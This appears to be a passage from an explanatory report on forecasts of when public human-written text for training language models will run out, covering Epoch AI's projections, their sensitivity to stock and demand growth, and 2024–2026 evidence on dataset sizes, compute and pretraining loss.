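Under this rule, the amount of text grows only with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fourfold a year, the amount of text doubles each year. The team combined the two projections with equal weight.

Projected training datasets reach the usable stock of text at around 400 trillion tokens, as the stock will have grown a little by then. A compute-optimal model trained on that much text would have about 20 trillion parameters and take 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The median forecast for reaching this point is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Fortune (2024) described this as a cliff two to eight years away.

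### Why doubling the stock adds only ten months

The date follows from a short calculation if both quantities grow at steady rates. Let S be the usable stock today, D the largest dataset today, and s and g the factors by which each grows in a year. They are equal after

ln(S/D) / (ln g − ln s) years

If the stock of usable text is 320 trillion tokens and grows by 5% a year, and a dataset of 10 trillion tokens grows 2.4-fold a year, the dataset will be as large as the stock after ln(320/10) / ln(2.4/1.05) = 3.47/0.83 = 4.2 years. Counting from the start of 2024, that is early 2028.

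Doubling the estimated stock of text, S, adds ln 2 to the numerator, which delays the date by 0.69/0.83 years, or about ten months. Ten times as much text would delay it by less than three years. The thirtyfold increase in the estimated stock between 2022 and 2024 therefore delayed it by only about four years.

The growth of demand matters much more. The table repeats the calculation for other stocks and growth rates.

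| Usable stock in 2024 | Demand grows 1.5-fold a year | 2-fold | 2.4-fold | 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 2030 | 2027 | 2026 | 2026 |
| 320 trillion | 2033 | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |
| 1,000 trillion | 2036 | 2031 | 2029 | 2028 |

By contrast, the growth of the stock has little effect on the forecast. Assuming that the web grows by 10% a year instead of not at all changes the middle date by about six months.

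Overtraining makes text run out sooner. A developer who uses five times as many tokens per parameter at the same compute needs √5, or 2.2, times as much text, which makes the forecast date about a year earlier. Villalobos and colleagues forecast 2027 for fivefold overtraining and 2025 for hundredfold overtraining, which needs ten times as much text.

The case of hundredfold overtraining comes from a model of a developer that maximises profit by dividing a fixed amount of compute between training and serving users. Demand for the developer's product rises as its prediction loss or price falls. If customers aren't very sensitive to price, the most profitable choice is close to the Chinchilla rule. If they are very sensitive to both price and quality, the most profitable choice is to train a small model on an enormous amount of text and sell its output cheaply. The team had no measurements of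 these sensitivities, so the model shows that extreme overtraining could be profitable but not that developers will choose it. Llama 3 70B was overtrained about tenfold, and if every developer did the same, the forecast date of exhaustion would come roughly 17 months sooner.

### Is 10–40% the right share to keep?

The quality adjustment is the least well-supported number on the supply side. FineWeb provides one check on it. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, so Common Crawl should hold around 58 trillion tokens of English text. FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens are 26% of that, which is within the assumed range. But only 4 trillion tokens, or 7% of the English text, remained after deduplication across all the crawls. If 7% applied to the whole web, the usable stock would be about 110 trillion tokens and the forecast exhaustion date would move to late 2026.

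The assumed share of web text that survives filtering could also be too low, because larger training budgets may justify looser filters. Keeping 60% of the text instead of 20% would delay the projected exhaustion date by 16 months. The gain from repeating text is also uncertain, because Qin and colleagues expect it to shrink for larger models.

Villalobos and colleagues' figures imply 50–200 trillion tokens before repetition, and an independent estimate is fairly close to the middle of that range. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there, in the limit?* (2024) suggests that a developer could reach 40–90 trillion tokens of public English text by using more of the web and some sources that are harder to get. Adding other languages might bring the total to 100–200 trillion, which looks like the upper limit.

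A harder problem is that one cut-off can't represent every kind of text. When Microsoft AI trained its 2026 model, it was already short of mathematical text, even though it was far from running out of text by the forecast's definition.

Machine-written pages also make the stock of human-written text harder to measure. Satharasi and Iyengar (2025), in *Future of AI Models*, cite one study that found some AI-generated material in 74.2% of new web pages, and another that estimated the machine-written share of the active web at 30–40%. The first figure includes pages with only one AI-written paragraph, so it is a poor measure of how much human writing is being lost. If 35% of the indexed text were machine-written and useless for training, the forecast exhaustion date would be about six months earlier.

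### Private text and other languages

The forecast covers only public text. Private text is more plentiful, but Villalobos and colleagues had to estimate it from very rough figures. For Facebook, they assumed that each month 3 billion users each write one post of 60 tokens and five comments of 26 tokens. That comes to about 7 trillion tokens a year, which they rounded up to 10 trillion, or 100 trillion over a decade. Educating Silicon's estimate is similar, at 140 trillion.

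One estimate of the text on all closed platforms comes from dividing the amount of text on each of four sites by that site's share of web traffic. The results range from 140 trillion tokens, based on Reddit, to 3,000 trillion, based on Facebook. The estimate is the geometric mean of the four results, 760 trillion. Messaging apps add perhaps another 1,000 trillion tokens. The calculation for messages mistakenly converts an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, when it should be about 7 at 0.8 words per token.

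These inputs are so rough that the interval of 1,900 to 5,200 trillion tokens for the whole web looks too narrow. But the exact figure has little effect on the forecast date of exhaustion. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that access to all of this private text would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. They doubt that developers could use much of it, because privacy law limits its use, its quality is lower, and competing companies hold it.

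The estimated stock of text already includes languages other than English, but may undercount them. The team's sample of the web was mainly English, and estimates of English's share of the web range from about 20% to 59%. If the true share is 20% instead of the 45% in Common Crawl, the web could hold 2.25 times as much text as the team calculated, which would delay the projected exhaustion by about a year.

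### Can pictures and video replace text?

Forecasts that count images and video as training text must convert them into tokens. One study cited by Villalobos and colleagues found that an image contains at least as much information as about three tokens, while software that prepares images for a model often uses hundreds. Villalobos's team took the geometric mean, about 30 tokens, for each image and each second of video. At that rate, a decade of photographs equals a few hundred trillion tokens, and all online video perhaps a quadrillion.

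Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published two months after the revised forecast, used 22 tokens instead. It estimated an effective stock of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens across text, images, video and audio, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The top of the range assumes that the stock doubles by 2030, that each image is worth 100 tokens, and that models make ten passes over the data.

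The exchange rate measures how many tokens a model would process, but it is unclear how much those tokens would teach the model about language, law or programming. Speech may be much of the useful content in a video, and it comes to no more than 4 or 5 tokens a second. Villalobos and colleagues found few experiments on whether training on images improves a model's work with text. Developers have good reason to use images if they want a model to understand them, but that is a different aim from replacing scarce text. The doubt is even stronger for data from astronomy and genomics, which is a thousand times more plentiful but noisy and highly repetitive.

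### Will demand keep its trend?

The forecast does not include prices. Developers in the model increase their use of text at the same rate until none is left, even though the last usable pages would be far more expensive to find, license and clean than the first. In practice, developers would probably slow down earlier and spend more on the substitutes described in previous sections. The stock might then last much longer than the forecast suggests, but additional text would already be expensive.

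The cost of compute also limits demand for text. A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would cost about $135 billion at October 2026 chip rental prices, seven times what OpenAI expected to spend on all its training that year. If the price of compute halves in two years, the run would still cost nearly $70 billion in late 2028. Hao and Merrill's analysis also suggests that developers who are short of text should slow their spending on chips, which would further reduce demand for text.

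Epoch AI has since revised its figures for the trend. Its *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, reports that the datasets of leading language models had been growing 2.7-fold a year. Using that rate in the calculation above brings the date forward by about six months, to late 2027. Epoch AI thought developers could plausibly use up public text even before 2027.

But demand may slow, according to the same report, because developers have shifted compute towards reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which needs little human text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and solutions, from which it generated trillions of tokens during training. If such training takes a growing share of compute, the use of human text can grow much more slowly even while total compute increases fourfold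 a year. If growth in the use of human text had slowed to 1.5-fold a year from 2024, the central date would have moved from 2028 to 2033, a longer delay than a tenfold increase in the stock would have caused.

### Would progress stop when the text runs out?

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), a summary of the first forecast, calls its own assumption of unchanged trends "unrealistic". It puts the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at about 20%. That figure is the geometric mean of estimates from some of Epoch AI's staff, so it reflects informed opinion rather than the model's output.

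The 2024 version is more specific about what developers could do. One option is to keep the text fixed and enlarge the model, which the team calls undertraining. With 300 trillion tokens and the refitted Chinchilla constants, this can deliver as much improvement as a hundredfold increase in compute with unlimited text, but it would take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. The team estimates that this could keep progress going, at a slowing pace, for another three to six years. Besiroglu, one of the team, sounded more worried when he told Fortune that the shortage was "a serious bottleneck" because developers could no longer scale up their models efficiently.

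More efficient training would also help. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given result falls 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.3 to 6.3. If the saving were split equally between text and parameters, the text needed for the same result would fall about 1.6-fold a year, and the effective size of a fixed stock would double every 18 months. That is slower than the 2.4-fold annual growth in demand, so it would ease the shortage but not end it. Nobody knows how much of the measured saving applies to text. Greater efficiency also may not postpone the forecast date, because developers may use it to build better models from the same amount of text.

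The team expected the most from synthetic data and from learning across different kinds of data. Epoch AI later made a speculative estimate of how much compute synthetic data might take. In its example, a developer wants to train a model with ten times the compute used for its current one. Having the current model reason step by step makes its output about as good as that of a model trained with ten times the compute, but takes ten times as much compute per token. Writing the whole training set this way would take about as much compute as training the new model on it, doubling the total. The estimate assumes that good answers make good training text, which is easier to believe for mathematics and code than for history or law.

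Villalobos and colleagues expected little from better data selection because the studies they knew of had found only small gains, equivalent to having 20% more text or smaller than the gain from tripling the dataset. The 12-fold gain from better datasets in the September 2026 experiment suggests that they were too pessimistic, at least for small models.

The team concluded that training mainly on public human text couldn't continue for another decade, but that developers would probably adopt other sources before that approach failed. In 2024, the leading developers spent far more on compute than on data, and the team predicted that this would reverse if data became the bottleneck.

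## Have the forecasts come true so far?

In the first forecast, made in 2022, Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest training dataset to catch up with the stock of high-quality text, then about 11 trillion tokens, in mid-2024. Meta released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, in April 2024, so they were about right on how fast datasets would grow. But developers didn't run short of good text, because they found that filtered web pages could replace most of the books and papers.

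The 2024 forecast has a median date of 2028, so it is too early to judge. However, it partly relied on the largest datasets continuing to grow 2.4-fold a year, from 10 trillion tokens in early 2024 to 58 trillion in 2026. That trend can already be checked against published dataset sizes.

### How large have training datasets become?

The developers of the strongest closed models rarely publish token counts, so the best evidence comes from open models and from Microsoft AI. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic, a startup that trains coding models, collected figures for four open models from their developers' technical reports. All the models below are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters (the active ones) for each token. The last column shows how much text the 20-token rule implies for the same compute.

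| Model | Active parameters | Tokens seen in pretraining | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens under the 20-token rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 680 | 5.7 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,400 | 2.9 trillion |
| Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 | 35 billion | 30 trillion | 860 | 4.6 trillion |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 360 | 4.7 trillion |
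| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 490 | 3.1 trillion |

None of these is close to 58 trillion. Two models from April 2025 used slightly more text than any of them, including the 2026 models. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, and Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, although Meta's figure includes images and video. Both were above the trend at the time, which was about 30 trillion.

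If 40 trillion tokens was still the record in mid-2026, the largest datasets had grown about 1.7-fold a year since early 2024. Continued growth at that rate would move the central date calculated earlier from early 2028 to late 2030, while a return to 2.4-fold growth would move it to early 2029. These dates apply only if the closed developers use similar amounts of text.

Tokens seen in training include repeats, and for some models they also include machine-written text, so they overstate how much human writing a developer used. Microsoft AI gives an unusually clear breakdown, in trillions of tokens:

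| Source | Unique tokens available | Tokens seen in training | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 16.4 | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.65 |
| PDFs | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.53 |
| General web text | 8.1 | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| Other text in languages besides English | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

Microsoft's model was trained on at most about 17 trillion distinct tokens, because the company repeated the code, science, maths and books and left much of the rest of the data unused.

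### What does Anthropic's compute figure imply?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so pretraining alone took less.

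The rule of 20 tokens per parameter greatly underestimates the training text of models with published token counts. The five models in the first table used 4 to 11 times as much text as the rule suggests. DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of Kaplan's limit, yet trained on 33 trillion tokens. The rule may therefore underestimate the text used for Claude models too. It implies that 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for a model with about 900 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens of text, which would put most Claude models at less than a third of the 58 trillion tokens that the trend implies for 2026.

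One reason is overtraining, which saves money when a company serves a model to many users. Another is that the rule came from ordinary models, which use all their parameters for every token. A sparse model can store what it learns in all its parameters, but the compute needed to train it depends on how many are active for each token. For its sparse models, Microsoft AI considers 100–200 tokens per active parameter close to compute-optimal, and it typically trains its main models on 500–1,000.

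The amount of text that 10²⁶ FLOP can cover grows with the square root of this ratio:

| Tokens per active parameter | Text used by a run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 20 | 18 trillion tokens |
| 60 | 32 trillion |
| 200 | 58 trillion |
| 860, as in Microsoft's model | 120 trillion |

Kaplan's statement is compatible with datasets well below the trend and with datasets twice as large as the trend predicts. In the LessWrong thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters and trained on 60 tokens for each, or about 27 trillion tokens in total. Nesov also points out that, because the statement says "most", Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. At the same ratio of tokens to active parameters, a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 55 trillion tokens.

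### Has text already run out?

Several prominent people have claimed that the forecasts have already come true. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that AI had reached "peak data" and compared data to a fossil fuel. He argued that compute keeps growing through better chips and larger clusters, while there is only one internet. He did not estimate how much of the internet's data developers had used.

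In January 2025, Elon Musk said in a livestreamed interview that AI developers had used up essentially all human knowledge in 2024 and would have to turn to synthetic data. He gave no figures, and the claim was wrong if taken literally. The largest published text datasets of 2024 had around 15 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl alone had an estimated 130 trillion, though much of the remainder was repetitive or of little use.

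Neema Raphael, Goldman Sachs's chief data officer, said on the bank's podcast in October 2025 that data had already run out. As an example of the effect on new models, he cited the theory that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had kept its costs down by training on other models' output. Even if true, this is weak evidence of a shortage, since a developer might use machine-written text because it is cheap. Raphael also thought that companies' own records still held a lot of untapped value.

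By contrast, Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, said in a 2026 interview that the field didn't seem to have hit the "data wall" yet (transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*). About two years earlier, he had thought that pretraining was reaching its limits. He reasoned that Anthropic's high prices suggest its models are larger than its competitors'. Larger models need more data, so he inferred that companies had found ways around the scarcity of internet text.

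Prices are an unreliable guide to model size, because they also depend on profit margins and on how efficiently the chips run. Nesov had used prices to estimate that the Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters, and cut the estimate to 450 billion after Kaplan's statement. Dubois works on post-training, and he declined to discuss OpenAI's pretraining in detail.

These speakers may not even disagree, because "running out" can mean at least three things:

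- Little cheap, useful text remains unused.
- A lack of text limits the largest training runs.
- AI progress is slowing because of that lack.

A shortage of cheap text might not limit the largest training runs if developers can reuse the text they have, rewrite it or pay for more. Even if it did, better training methods or reinforcement learning could keep progress from slowing.

Microsoft's figures show that scarcity depends on the kind of text. After training, Microsoft still had about 12 trillion unused tokens from a crawler that obeys robots.txt. More than half were in languages other than English, and most of the rest were general web text. Microsoft preferred to repeat its code and mathematics rather than train on those pages.

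### Does a lack of text limit the largest runs?

Microsoft's run took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixteenth of Kaplan's limit. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP with the same ratio of text to active parameters would need 120 trillion tokens, or four passes over everything Microsoft collected, including the text it left out. Training on 200 tokens per active parameter would need only two passes, but the model would have twice as many active parameters and cost more to serve. At this scale, the supply of text could start to affect the choice of model size, though it wouldn't prevent the run.

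Microsoft AI has also found that narrow, repetitive text helps a larger model less. It prepared one training mix with extra science and mathematics, and another that was about half code. In small tests, models trained on the science-heavy mix were better at predicting unseen scientific text. When Microsoft trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mix, using about 20 trillion tokens per model, the science-heavy model led at first but fell behind about halfway through.

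The team suspects two scientific sources that contained many near-duplicates and little variety. These sources made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mix but only 0.3% of the other. If this explanation is right, adding more text of the same kind won't be enough to train a larger model well. But the comparison involved only two large models, and their training mixes also differed in other ways.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* offers a simpler explanation for why pretraining runs stopped growing for a while: chips were scarce, and other ways to improve models took less compute. GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size implied by the trend of earlier GPT models, would have needed at least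 200,000 of them for months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments, and reinforcement learning offered similar gains for much less compute.

Josh You didn't expect another attempt at a 10²⁷ FLOP training run until 2027. If he is right, the slower growth in datasets is weak evidence about the supply of text, because developers haven't yet done the runs that would test it. The 2024 forecast could then turn out to have predicted exhaustion too early because compute grew more slowly than expected, even if its estimate of the stock of text is accurate.

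### Has progress slowed?

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss is the best public evidence on whether the forecasts have come true. Pachocki published it in November 2026 to help companies agree on common safety limits. It covers 13 base models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, including one it hasn't released. OpenAI tested them all on the same set of its own code, which it kept out of training.

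GPT-4o has a loss of about 0.904, and OpenAI's first model with groundbreaking results in mathematics has a loss of 0.76. At the rate Cotra and Denain calculated for 2022 through 2025, that drop would have taken six and a half years. At the rate since February 2026, about seven times as fast, it would take 11 months. If a fixed supply of text had become the main limit, the loss should have levelled off as OpenAI added compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, therefore takes the falling loss as confirmation that pretraining is still improving.

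Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also gives some support to the pessimists of 2024 and 2025. It notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. GPT-4.5 did better, but it was a larger model. Sutskever, Musk and Raphael all spoke during this flat period, so the slowdown they described in pretraining was real at OpenAI, although a shortage of chips could also explain it.

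Measurement problems may exaggerate the change in speed. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens were longer on average, each would be harder to predict, which would hide some of the improvement between those two models. But a change that early can't explain the steep fall in 2026. The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

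A test on code is also a poor guide to the supply of other text. Code made up more than half of the text used to train Microsoft's model, and developers can generate more code and check whether it runs. If OpenAI raised the share of code in its training mix, its models would get better at predicting code without new books, news or legal text. Raschka lists the amount of code in the mix among the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains.

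Kaplan responded to Pachocki with Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) explains that each company tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not the levels. Anthropic's curve makes it less likely that the improvement is specific to OpenAI, but it also covers only code.

A chart of loss against release date can't separate the effects of text, algorithms and compute, so Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which would at least remove the effect of higher spending. overfeed.news reports that, according to OpenAI, step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower the loss, so longer thinking when a model answers can't explain the fall in loss. OpenAI also says that many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027, which suggests it expects much of the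 future improvement to come from new methods.

Magic's results show how much such methods might contribute. In September 2026, the company reported that its training recipe was more than 10 times as compute-efficient as those of the leading open models. A model trained with the recipe matched DeepSeek V4 Pro on private code with about a fiftieth of the compute, for about $0.5 million. A run ten times larger cost about $4 million and had a lower loss than any open model Magic tested. Magic credits tens of changes to the architecture, optimiser, training objective and data selection, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

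Such a reduction in compute would also make the supply of text last longer. If the ratio of tokens to active parameters stays the same, cutting compute to a fiftieth cuts the text required to about a seventh, so matching DeepSeek V4 Pro would take less than 5 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion. But Magic does not disclose its token counts, and it could have trained a smaller model on much more text than that.

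These are Magic's own measurements, and the advantage depends heavily on the subject. Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the compute multiplier was 48 on private code, 127 on worked solutions to maths problems and 21 on mathematics papers. Magic wants to build models for coding and AI research, and gave less priority to local news, sport and facts about notable people. Other companies' gains look smaller. By Magic's account, Kimi K3 appears to be 2.5 times as compute-efficient as Kimi K2, and Meta's Muse Spark 3.3 times.

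Capabilities kept improving even while pretraining loss was nearly flat. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but oaoage reports that their scores on a broad capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on the index (137 against 149), because o3 had received much more reinforcement learning.

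In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress in three of the four measures it examined. Models trained to reason had brought a one-off jump in performance and were then improving two to three times as fast as other models. METR's November 2026 evaluations, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also suggest faster progress in skills useful for AI research.

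A shortage of text could still slow progress. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that newer open models score higher than older ones with the same pretraining loss. This improvement has been 52% as fast as that of the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If a lack of text stopped pretraining loss from falling, progress might therefore continue at about half its current speed. Ivanov isn't sure that the estimate applies to closed models, or that it would hold if post-training and longer reasoning became the only ways to improve.
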